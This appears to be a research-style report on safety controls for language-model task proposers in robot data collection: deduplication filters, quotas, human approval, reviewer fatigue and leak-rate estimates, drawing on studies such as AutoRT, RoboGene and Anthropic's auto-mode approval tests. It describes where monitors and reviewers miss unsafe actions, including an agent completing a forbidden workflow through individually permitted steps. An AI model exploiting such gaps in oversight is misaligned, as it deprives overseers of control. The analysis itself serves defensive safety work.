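The cosines are approximate because the average squared distance is larger than the square of the average distance. If the distances had a standard deviation of 0.1, the true average cosine would be 0.005 lower. The "optimal" value is close to the highest average distance that a large set can reach. Two embeddings can be up to 2 apart if they point in opposite directions, but many embeddings cannot all point away from one another.

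AutoRT's tasks were more varied than the hand-designed ones by this measure, though the improvement over RT-1 was modest. Some of the improvement may come from adjectives, which can make a sentence more distinctive without necessarily changing how the arm moves. Ahn and colleagues found that FlexCap described objects in more detail than PaLI, especially their colours, and this led to tasks such as "Pick up the blue and yellow object".

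Duplicates also barely change the average distance between tasks. If 50 completely unrelated tasks are each written twice, half of the 100 tasks are redundant, but only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs are duplicates, so the average distance falls only from 1.414 to 1.400. A laboratory can detect repetition better by checking each task's distance to its nearest neighbour. A high average doesn't prove that the tasks are useful either, since random sentences about unrelated subjects would score well.

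### AutoRT's visual score

AutoRT's second measure scored each episode by how much its images differed from earlier data. It resembles a measure from research on removing duplicate documents from language-model training data, but AutoRT again used its own measure only for scoring.

The encoder was a version of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space. Researchers had trained it further to match an episode's first and last images with a caption. The software sorted the embeddings of earlier episodes into 1,000 clusters and calculated the centre of each. A new episode's score was the distance from its embedding to the nearest centre, so more unusual episodes scored higher.

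All three of AutoRT's collect policies scored higher than RT-1's dataset. Teleoperation scored highest, but even the scripted pick beat RT-1, whose data came entirely from teleoperation. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to AutoRT's more varied surroundings. The score therefore depends heavily on the scene, since a script that can only pick things up did better than people performing a range of tasks. It also uses only the first and last images, so it doesn't distinguish between two ways of moving a cup to the same place.

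Comparing episodes with cluster centres can also give repeated scenes high scores. If a robot records the same strange scene ten times, all ten recordings can lie far from every centre and score highly. Their scores fall only when the software recalculates the clusters with the new recordings included. A nearest-neighbour filter would flag the second recording immediately.

In a small pilot, the robot read out each episode's score, and a human supervisor rearranged the scene between episodes to raise the score. The resulting scenes had more distracting objects, askew tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs.

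Ahn and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that a diversity score can provide quick feedback during collection, and unusual scenes may well help a robot cope with clutter. But the supervisor could raise the score without changing the task, for example by overturning a bin next to the can the robot has to pick up. Ahn and colleagues don't report whether a robot learned more from these scenes, and the score doesn't measure safety. A laboratory that rewarded a task proposer for the same score should expect odd arrangements of objects before new skills.

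### Filters in other systems

Filtering generated tasks comes from language-model training. In Self-Instruct (2022), a language model writes its own training instructions, and a new instruction is discarded if its wording overlaps too much with an earlier one. SemDeDup (2023) instead compares embeddings to remove near-duplicates from existing training data.

Robot task generators often check for problems other than duplication. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes GenSim, which writes libraries of tasks as simulation code, and RoboLab, which returns syntax errors and problems with simulated objects to the generator. Checks like RoboLab's help ensure that a task will run, but an exact copy of a working task would pass them. The survey also separates generating tasks from generating data, since another solution to a task is not necessarily a new task. A duplicate filter for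 proposals applies to task generation, and it shouldn't remove demonstrations that a robot needs for learning.

The clearest recent example of deduplication in robotics involves recordings. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) trained a model that predicts video of a robot from its planned movements. They combined existing robot datasets with videos of people using their hands, and found that many episodes repeated similar tasks in the same place.

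The filter has two stages. First, an image encoder produces an embedding from five evenly spaced frames of each episode, and the software flags every pair of episodes with a cosine similarity above 0.95. For each flagged pair, it then resamples the movement in both episodes to 64 steps and calculates the root-mean-square distance between the two paths. The pair counts as a duplicate only if this distance is below a second threshold, which adapts to the data. The filter therefore keeps two recordings from the same kitchen if the arm moves differently enough.

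The datasets originally contained 2,165,359 episodes, of which 180,657 (8%) remained after all the filters. In AgiBot-Beta, 6.5% of about a million episodes remained. These figures reflect more than deduplication, because other filters removed short clips, recordings from moving cameras, nearly static recordings and episodes in which the arm was out of view. They still show how little of a large robot dataset may remain when its users have strict requirements.

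### Telling the model not to repeat itself

Filtering recordings saves training time but not the work of collecting them. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and tries to choose better tasks in advance. The system collects data for one target task, such as putting a lemon in a drawer, when the robot has little access to the place where it will work. A vision-language model proposes related tasks in other rooms. After people or scripts have collected some recordings, the software estimates how much each task helps with the target and collects more recordings of the most helpful one.

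GUILD relies on its prompt to prevent repeats. The prompt for new tasks includes a ranked list of the earlier ones and an instruction not to repeat any of them, which then appears again in capital letters. The prompt also suggests using similar objects in different scenes, or different objects in the same scene.

A ban like this is easy to add and needs no threshold. Unlike AutoRT's ban on boring tasks, it includes the list the model needs to follow the ban. But the model can still ignore it, and the list grows with the dataset. Listing AutoRT's 6,650 instructions would make the prompt very long. A laboratory could use embeddings to find the 20 stored tasks most relevant to the current scene and list only those.

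Dass and colleagues tested a version that proposed new tasks without the ranked feedback. On three simulated target tasks, average success was 59.2%, compared with 64.9% for the full system. Most of the difference came from one task, on which success fell from 69.6% to 55.3%. The test is weak evidence about the ban itself, because removing the feedback also removed information about which earlier tasks were useful.

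Other results from GUILD suggest that strict filters are risky. For one simulated target task, which involved putting a book in a desk caddy, the system spent by far the largest share of its budget on an extremely similar task. A filter with the target task in its store might have rejected that similar task, which was the most useful proposal.

The physical experiments included a fixed list of about 50 tasks in six scenes. "Open the drawer" and "Close the drawer" each appear in three scenes, and three other instructions each appear twice. A text filter would remove seven of these tasks, even though the scenes differ in their appliances, table textures and backgrounds. If a laboratory wants recordings from several scenes, it should compare tasks only within the same scene or include the scene in the comparison.

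### Text similarity in RoboGene's tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the task descriptions from each source were, using cosine similarity and two families of word-overlap scores. One of these scores, BLEU-4, is based on matching sequences of up to four words. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 100, and lower values mean more varied text. The last two columns repeat each source's skill coverage and how often the robot trained on its tasks succeeded under changed conditions.

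| Source of tasks | Cosine similarity | BLEU-4 | Skill coverage | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 69.84 | 56.45 | 48.4% | – |
| Human designers | 68.88 | 55.55 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.64 | 2.71 | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.63 | 3.23 | 24.6% | 17.8% |
| RoboGene | 29.07 | 1.75 | 91.5% | 40.2% |

RoboGene did best on every measure, but in the other rows text similarity was only loosely related to the other measures. The rule-based program had the most repetitive text despite covering a fairly wide range of skills, probably because it put different objects and skills into the same simple sentences. The human designers' descriptions had about twice the cosine similarity to one another that GPT-4o's did, yet the robot trained on the designers' tasks did slightly better than the one trained on GPT-4o's.

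RoboGene's tasks were also only slightly less similar to each other than GPT-4o's (a cosine similarity of 29 against 35), so varied wording alone is unlikely to explain its robot's much higher success rate. These values can't be compared directly with AutoRT's, because different encoders give the same sentences different similarity scores.

### Different words for the same motion

A sentence encoder can usually match simple synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", but it is less reliable when one task names a goal and another names an action. "Clean up the spill" and "wipe the table with the sponge" may lead to the same recording, but the sentences have little in common. Lowering the similarity threshold enough to catch this pair would also reject many distinct tasks.

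The opposite problem occurs when a small change in wording matters. In one of AutoRT's evaluations, the researchers put a sponge and a cloth on a table and gave the robot instructions that included "wipe the desk with the sponge" and "wipe the desk with the cloth". The motion is nearly the same, but the robot has to choose the right object. Removing either task from the dataset gives the robot less practice at following instructions.

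Tasks that differ only in wording can still be worth keeping for a learned controller like the one in *PlayWorld*, which is sensitive to wording. A script or a teleoperator is more likely to produce the same motion when a task is reworded, so a laboratory might filter more strictly for those two collect policies.

### Similar words for different risks

"Pour water on the plant" and "pour water on the laptop" differ by one noun, but the second is much riskier. Training on general text doesn't specifically teach an encoder to place them far apart. The same problem arises with "put the can on the stove" and "put the can on the shelf", or "hand over the spoon" and "hand over the knife".

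The damage depends on what the software does with a match. If it only rejects tasks, it will block a dangerous task that happens to match a safe one. But the log will record a duplicate, so nobody will learn that the task proposer suggested pouring water on a laptop. If the checker runs first, it can reject the task as dangerous, and the laboratory can count it when measuring recall.

A more dangerous design would save checking time by automatically approving any task within the similarity threshold of an approved task. The software would then approve the laptop task without a check because it is similar to the plant task. Similarity to a safe task should never be enough for acceptance.

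Deduplication can also raise the share of unsuitable tasks among those the robot attempts, if the filter removes many repeated, harmless tasks and few unusual ones. Suppose the checker has accepted 100 tasks, 5 of them unsuitable. If the filter removes 40 acceptable tasks and none of the unsuitable ones, the leak rate rises from 5% to 8.3% (5 of 60), although the checker has made no new mistakes. AutoRT's leaks under its diversity prompt make this a realistic concern.

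### Other ways to recognise a repeat

Several kinds of information can supplement the sentence embedding, but some are available only after the robot has moved.

| What the software compares | When available | Same motion, different words | Similar words, different risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-skill pairs | Before the attempt | Catches many cases | Separates a plant from a laptop |
| Images of the scene | Before the attempt | Can show that the scene is the same | May miss a difference in the instruction |
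| Movement paths | After the attempt | Catches most cases | Misses it if the arm moves the same way |
| A language model's judgement | Before the attempt | Depends on the model and prompt | Depends on the model and prompt |

The easiest addition is to count object-skill pairs, as Zhang and colleagues do for the novelty score in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*. A reworded task doesn't count as new if the software extracts the same object and skill. Pouring something on a laptop would count as new, so a separate safety check is still essential. Pairs also miss differences within a skill. For example, folding a towel in half and folding it around a bottle would count as the same task.

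By default, the same system uses a language model to merge or rewrite near-duplicate skills in the robot's library after every five rounds of play. Merging is safer than deletion because it can keep a useful detail from each version. However, these skills are pieces of code that the robot practises in simulation, and two recordings from a physical arm can't be merged as simply.

Images and movement paths work best together, as in OSCAR. An image taken before the attempt can show that the robot faces the same table and objects, but not what it is about to do. A path shows whether the motion was new, but only after the attempt has taken up laboratory time. The software can still use the result to avoid a third attempt. If the last five supposedly different wiping tasks produced nearly identical paths, the software could lower the threshold for wiping or put all five under one quota.

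A language model can make finer distinctions if its prompt defines a duplicate carefully. *MANGO* (2026), which generates tests for learned robot controllers, uses such a prompt on its library of actions. The model looks for actions that have the same effect but different names. It must not merge actions with opposite results or distinct goals, such as opening and closing a drawer.

A laboratory would need to change the prompt before using it for data collection. The prompt allows the model to merge actions that differ only in object, joint or location, because one test action with a changeable object can replace several. But a data collector may want recordings with each object, and the risk may also depend on the object. The original wording would allow the model to merge pouring water on a plant with pouring water on a laptop.

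A judge also needs the earlier tasks as input, but RoboGene's novelty critic receives only the new draft in the published algorithm. A practical approach is to retrieve the five nearest tasks by embedding and give them to the judge, along with the scene and the collect policy. Retrieving only five tasks keeps the prompt short, and the judge makes the final decision. This will still miss a repeat if the earlier task is worded too differently to be among the five, unless the software also retrieves tasks with the same object-skill pairs.

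### The missing robot experiment

None of these robot projects tested whether filtering proposed tasks with embeddings improves a physical robot. AutoRT measured diversity without filtering, and OSCAR filtered recordings to train a video model. There is therefore no good basis for recommending a threshold or predicting how many tasks a filter would discard.

A laboratory could test a near-duplicate filter by running one task proposer with and without it, then collecting the same number of episodes from each set of accepted tasks. It would train a copy of the same controller on each set and compare the two on new tasks and in new scenes. If the numbers of episodes weren't equal, the filtered set would be smaller and the test would mix the effects of variety and quantity. People should also label a sample of the rejected tasks, including their risks. A third set, with as many tasks removed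 at random as the filter rejected, would show whether the similarity score did better than random removal.

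## Human approval of proposed tasks

Some unsuitable tasks get past the checker, the quota and the duplicate filter, and a person who reads the remaining tasks can catch some of them. A laboratory can use a reviewer in three ways:

- to approve or reject every task before a robot attempts it
- to audit a random sample of tasks, so that the laboratory can estimate its leak rate
- to read only high-risk tasks, such as those that a checker marks as doubtful or that involve a hazardous object.

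Auditing and selective review are both forms of sampled approval, but an audit measures how many unsuitable tasks get through, while selective review is meant to stop them.

### What remains after a review

Suppose a checker has accepted *L* unsuitable tasks. A reviewer reads a randomly chosen share *s* of all the accepted tasks and rejects a share *d* of the unsuitable ones among them, so *d* is the reviewer's recall. On average, the reviewer reads *sL* unsuitable tasks and rejects *sdL* of them. The number that remains is

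*L* − *sdL* = *L*(1 − *sd*).

In ordinary scenes, 6.5% of the tasks that AutoRT's checker accepts are unsuitable, which is 65 in every 1,000. If a reviewer with 80% recall reads 10% of the accepted tasks, about 60 unsuitable ones remain, because 65 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 59.8. The table gives the number remaining for other combinations.

| Share reviewed | Recall 60% | Recall 80% | Recall 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
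| 10% | 61.1 | 59.8 | 58.5 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 39.0 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 26.0 | 13.0 | 0 |

If a reviewer checks only 100 of 1,000 proposed tasks, 90% of the unsuitable tasks remain even if the reviewer makes no mistakes, because nobody has looked at the other 900. The reviewer's recall, meaning the share of unsuitable tasks they catch among those they read, matters much more when they read every task.

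An audit can protect the unreviewed tasks only if the laboratory acts on the result before the robots start. It could hold back all 1,000 tasks, have someone read 100, and release the rest only if none of the 100 is unsuitable. If the batch contains 65 unsuitable tasks, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is about 0.1%, so a careful reviewer would almost certainly find one and stop the release. This procedure suits a system like RoboGene, which writes tasks in advance. AutoRT writes its tasks when the robot is already at the table, so an audit would be too late for those tasks and could only improve later ones.

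### Estimating the leak rate

Small samples give rough estimates. If a reviewer finds 6 unsuitable tasks in a random sample of 100, the estimated leak rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12%.

The reviewer's mistakes also shift the estimate. If the true leak rate is 6.5% and the reviewer catches 80% of the unacceptable tasks, the reported rate would average 5.2%. If the reviewer also wrongly rejected 2% of the acceptable tasks, it would average 7.1%. Having a second person label the same sample independently would expose some of these mistakes.

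If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen tasks and finds none unsuitable, the leak rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* tasks are acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no unsuitable tasks in a sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, which still allows up to 10 unsuitable tasks in every 1,000. Lowering the limit to about 0.1% would require a sample of 3,000 with none unsuitable.

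The rule assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. With 80% recall, the bound for 300 tasks rises from 1% to 1.25%.

The bound also assumes random sampling, so every accepted task must have had the same chance of selection. The first 300 tasks on a Monday might all come from two tidy kitchens and reveal little about the rest of the building. Tasks from one scene also tend to share its hazards, so ten tasks from each of 30 scenes provide less information than one task from each of 300. The bound applies only to the system that produced the sample, so the laboratory needs a new sample if the model, prompt or objects change.

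### Separate samples for rare categories

A low overall leak rate can hide a high rate in one category. Teleoperation made up 4% of AutoRT's episodes, so a random sample of 300 episodes would include only about 12 teleoperated ones. Suppose 13% of the teleoperation tasks were unsuitable and none of the others were. The overall leak rate would then be about 0.5%, and there would be a 19% chance that all 12 teleoperation tasks in the sample were acceptable. In that case, the laboratory would correctly conclude that its overall leak rate was below 1%, but it could say with 95% confidence only that the teleoperation rate was below about 22%.

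The laboratory can fix this problem by drawing a separate random sample from each category that matters, such as teleoperation tasks or tasks with hazardous objects. To estimate the overall leak rate, it multiplies each category's leak rate by that category's share of all tasks and adds the results. Pooling the samples would give the rare categories too much weight.

### Choosing which tasks to review

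Selective review uses the same formula, except that *s* becomes the share of unsuitable tasks that the reviewer sees. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 accepted tasks, including 39 of the 65 unsuitable ones, so *s* is 60%. A reviewer with 80% recall would leave about 34 unsuitable tasks, compared with about 60 if the reviewer read 100 tasks chosen at random.

The benefit of human review depends on how well the checker flags doubtful tasks, since a checker that is confident but wrong about a task would not flag it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY, in which two AI systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases.

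Reviewing only flagged tasks does not provide an estimate of the overall leak rate, because nobody reads the unflagged ones. A laboratory could have its reviewer read every flagged task plus a small random sample of the others. If the sample repeatedly contains the same kind of unsuitable task, the laboratory should start flagging that kind.

### AutoRT's human and physical safeguards

In AutoRT, whether a person reviewed a task depended on the collect policy. Teleoperators checked that a task was sensible before driving the arm. Ahn and colleagues explain that the teleoperator was already available to give feedback, so the check needed no extra staff. It also happened to cover teleoperation, the riskiest policy.

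The teleoperators rejected all 14 tasks. This is encouraging, but 14 correct rejections are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%. Ahn and colleagues do not say whether the labellers knew the teleoperators' decisions. If they did, the agreement between the two groups would be less informative.

Nobody had to approve tasks for the scripted pick or RT-2. For these, the team relied on supervision and physical limits, most of which also applied during teleoperation.

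| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous objects | Staff clear the area during regular operation | Objects that people bring in later |
| Driving limits | Each robot stays within a set area | Hazards inside the area |
| Line-of-sight supervision | At least one person keeps all the robots in view, unless a barrier surrounds the workspace | Accidents that happen too quickly or while the person is busy |
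| Force limit | The robot pauses if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold | Harm that takes little force, such as a spill |
| Stop button | A person disengages the robot immediately | Anything nobody notices in time |

Removing hazardous objects reduces *L* itself, so it helps even if nobody reviews the tasks. The force limit and the stop button act only after the robot has started moving. They can prevent a crushed hand, but water poured on a laptop may damage it before anyone reaches the button.

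Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch. A supervisor watching five robots can spot an arm reaching for a glass but is unlikely to read every task. Ahn and colleagues prioritized teleoperation, even if supervisors then helped the other robots less often. They conclude that some human supervision is still necessary because a small share of unsafe tasks will always pass the checker.

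They also point out that teleoperators' rejections could be used to improve the task proposals. RoboGene does this.

### RoboGene's feedback memory

When a task proposed by RoboGene fails human review or a trial on a real robot, the operator explains why in ordinary language. A language model, GPT-4o in the published algorithm, turns the explanation into a general guideline. The software stores the guideline with an embedding of the task and its circumstances. For each later draft, it retrieves the guidelines with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the refiner's prompt.

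Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the system proposed that a pair of stationary Franka arms pick up a marker and write the number 2 on a whiteboard lying on the table. The operator scored the task as infeasible because the arms' controls were mirrored, which made it impossible to trace an asymmetric shape precisely. The operator of the Franka arms works from the opposite side of the table, whereas the operator of the laboratory's AgileX robot faces the same way as the robot.

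The language model generalised the complaint into a stored guideline covering all fine writing and asymmetric drawing on robots that face their operator. Under the guideline, such tasks should be moved to a robot that faces the same way as its operator, or replaced with coarse movements such as pushing and wiping. When the system later drafted a task for the Franka arms to draw an arrow, the software retrieved the guideline, and the refiner changed the task to wiping the whiteboard with an eraser in straight strokes. The operators completed all 250 recordings of the new task.

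The revised task was feasible, but it replaced an uncommon skill with a common one. The robot arms could probably have drawn an arrow if the operator had stood on the other side or if the software had corrected for the mirroring. The guideline allows such a correction, but the refiner used the easier solution. If the laboratory later rearranged its equipment, the guideline would keep steering the system away from writing until somebody deleted or amended it. A mistaken rejection could have the same lasting effect, so people should review the stored guidelines from time to time.

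Across the full set of tasks, however, RoboGene's memory did not reduce variety compared with a version that kept least-frequently-used sampling and the critics but had no memory.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical feasibility | 0.850 | 0.990 |
| Logical validity | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Object coverage | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Skill coverage | 81.4% | 91.5% |

Without the memory, 150 of every 1,000 teleoperated attempts would fail, while only 10 would fail with it. The researchers removed three components in turn, and removing the memory affected feasibility by far the most.

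Zhang and colleagues also tracked the correction rate, the share of tasks that people had to revise. This rate fell from about 6% to 2% as feedback accumulated, while the rate for human-designed tasks stayed near 10%. The memory is the most likely cause, given the feasibility results. But a correction rate also falls when reviewers become less attentive, so a laboratory that tracks it should also check some of the approved tasks. RoboGene's teleoperated attempts checked whether approved tasks were feasible, but not whether they were safe.

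### Missing rare problems

At a correction rate of 6%, a reviewer finds a faulty task about once in every 17, and at 2%, once in every 50. Faults this rare are harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In early experiments with images resembling X-rays of luggage, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

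Experienced people also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. Participants missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set with many more positive cases. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in the smartphone app Airport Scanner, whose players were also very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared.

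When targets are rare, both false alarms and correct detections usually fall, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner.

These experiments involved searching pictures, so their percentages don't transfer directly to reviewing written tasks. A sentence such as "put the can on the stove" has no clutter to hide the hazard. Stopping early matters less when there are only six words to read, but more if the reviewer also has to look for a knife in a photograph of the scene. The tendency to demand stronger evidence before flagging a hazard could affect both kinds of review, so a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless tasks may well approve a doubtful one.

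If the effect does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of unsuitable tasks as the checker improves. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 tasks and has the mammographers' miss rates of 12% when unsuitable tasks are common and 30% when they are rare. If the checker left 65 unsuitable tasks, the reviewer would miss about 8. If a better checker left only 10, the reviewer would miss 3. The better checker would still be worth having, but a laboratory that assumed the miss rate would stay at 12% would expect only about one unsuitable task to remain.

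Researchers have tested several remedies:

- Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses happened because people had seen the target but answered too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer recovered many of these. Later experiments with realistic luggage images found that this option did not eliminate the effect.
- *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each.

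Both could be adapted for robot tasks. The software could wait a few seconds before sending an approved task to the robot, so the reviewer can undo a hasty approval. It could also ask the reviewer to name the riskiest of ten proposals before approving any. That question always has an answer, so the reviewer has to compare the tasks even when all ten are safe. No published study has tested either adaptation with robot tasks.

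### Trusting the system's proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for independent evidence. It is a particular concern when a reviewer knows that a checker has already approved the task.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in programming by asking 36 people to complete tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

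Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described how such habits develop. One had checked a system's work closely at first, then stopped once it seemed reliable. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Robot tasks can mislead reviewers in the same way. A reviewer can easily see that "open keyboard" is wrong, but may approve pouring water from a bottle with its cap on because the task sounds reasonable. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor measure of recall. Hiding the checker's verdict until the reviewer has answered might help, although Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this.

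### Approving one request after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval habits. It compares human approval with an automatic check for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company has an interest in the result. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

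The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

How much a human reviewer adds to an automatic check depends on how many of the check's misses the reviewer catches. The automatic check missed 116 commands, of which people had rejected only 6, or 5%. It blocked 937 commands, of which people had rejected 137, or 15%. Adding human approval to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A laboratory that measures a reviewer's recall on all unsuitable tasks may overestimate how many of the checker's misses that reviewer will catch.

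The testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that were not their own, so they had less to lose than an operator standing next to a robot. Shell commands are also harder to read than most robot tasks. AutoRT's teleoperators, who had to carry out each task themselves, caught all 14 of the checker's misses. The 13.6% figure therefore shows that routine approval is risky, but it does not predict the rate in a robot laboratory. The decline during a session is more likely to occur there too, since reviewers of robot tasks also answer the same question repeatedly. Shorter sessions would be a sensible precaution, though the experiment did not test them.

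In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This doesn't prove that people review plans more carefully, because most permission requests are probably safe and people may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. Still, it may help to show the reviewer one list of a robot's proposed tasks per scene and ask for a considered decision, instead of interrupting them for each task.

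Other research on AI agents suggests that frequent approval requests can weaken review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without a prompt, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

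Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. AutoRT's line-of-sight supervision similarly relies on a person watching for trouble and stepping in. This kind of supervision suits tasks whose mistakes a person can stop or reverse, such as putting a cup on the wrong shelf, but a person needs to approve a task before the arm moves if it could cause spills, cuts or breakages.

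### Sending fewer tasks to the reviewer

A sensitive automatic filter can reduce the number of approval requests and increase the share of unsuitable tasks among those a person reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter, in which a fast first check leans towards blocking and a slower check reconsiders only the actions that the first one flags. The first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With both checks, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

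A robot laboratory could keep the first check and replace the second with a human reviewer. If a filter with the same error rates examined the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example, it would flag about 61 of the 65 unsuitable tasks and 79 of the 935 acceptable ones. The reviewer would read about 140 tasks instead of 1,000, and 43% of them would be unsuitable instead of 6.5%. If the reviewer caught 80% of the unsuitable tasks they read, about 16 would remain, compared with 13 if they read everything. But if reading everything lowered that rate to 70%, about 20 would remain, more than with the filter.

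A filter for robot tasks might not be this accurate, especially on tasks that have already passed one checker. The 6.6% is also rough because it comes from only 52 actions. Anthropic says its automatic checks should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Better information can help reviewers catch more of the requests they should reject. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who approved or rejected an AI agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains the full invoices.

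Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The table shows the results converted to recall and false rejection rate.

| What the reviewer saw | Recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% |
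| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest interfaces. More information also took longer to read.

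The main finding probably applies to robot tasks, because their risk often depends on facts the task description leaves out. "Move the cup to the desk" is safe if the cup is empty, but not if the robot has just filled it and a laptop is on the desk. A reviewer who sees only the task is like the volunteers who saw the short description. A better screen would show the current camera image, the collect policy, any relevant rule and what the robot has just done. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. For a robot, this could be a short statement of the worst likely result, such as "water may reach the laptop".

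Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so its recall figures don't account for the low-prevalence effect. A laboratory could measure its own reviewers' performance by copying Anthropic's method and mixing known unsuitable tasks into the normal list. If a reviewer rejected 40 of 50 planted tasks, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The planted tasks should resemble those that have passed the checker, since obvious dangers would inflate the estimate. The software must also remove every planted task after the decision, so that a robot never receives one approved by mistake.

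## Combining the controls and counting operator time

Software can compare embeddings or update a counter using almost no operator time, but people still have to write the rules, label examples, read tasks and pick up whatever the robot drops. A laboratory combining the four controls therefore needs to know which of these jobs take the most time.

### One-off and recurring work

Some jobs come up once per project, and others come up with every task or every hour of robot operation:

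```
operator time = one-off work
              + tasks read x time to read one
              + physical trials x time per trial
              + corrections x time per correction
              + hours spent supervising
              + resets x time per reset
```

Each control has both kinds of cost, in different proportions.

| Control | One-off work | Recurring work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and checker | Writing rules and worked examples, labelling proposals to measure recall | Amending rules, relabelling when the model or prompt changes |
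| Quotas | Building lists of objects and skills, marking hazardous items | Adding new items, fetching rarely used objects, reviewing suspended categories |
| Near-duplicate removal | Labelling pairs to set the threshold | Repeating the labelling as the store grows |
| Human approval | Training reviewers, designing the screen they use | Reading tasks, running trials, correcting tasks, explaining rejections |

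Time spent on supervision and resets isn't attributable to any one control, because a laboratory needs both whenever its robots run. The controls can still affect how much time they take. For example, a task that sends a ball off the table requires a reset even if it is safe.

One-off work adds the most time per proposal in small projects. Suppose a laboratory spends eight hours on its rules and 30 seconds on each of 1,137 objects, the length of RoboGene's list. It also labels 200 pairs of tasks to set a similarity threshold and 800 proposals to measure the checker's recall, at ten seconds each. The total is about 20 hours, which is more than a minute per proposal for 1,000 proposals but only about 1.5 seconds for 50,000.

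### RoboGene's estimate for 900 tasks

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed published estimate of operator time for self-proposed tasks. They compare 900 human-designed tasks with 900 from RoboGene, and assume that people read and physically try every task in both sets.

| Work | Time allowed | Manual design | RoboGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | 10.9 minutes per task | 163.50 h | – |
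| Reading tasks | 10 seconds per task | 2.50 h | 2.50 h |
| Physical trials | Five per task, 30 seconds each | 37.50 h | 37.50 h |
| Correcting tasks | 60 seconds per correction | 1.47 h | 0.30 h |
| Summarising feedback for the memory | 30 seconds per correction | – | 0.15 h |
| Total | | 204.97 h | 40.45 h |

Almost all of the 80% reduction in total time comes from design. Excluding design time, the manually designed tasks take 41.47 hours and RoboGene's take 40.45. RoboGene's lower correction rate (2.01%, compared with 9.78% for the human designers) accounts for this difference of about an hour.

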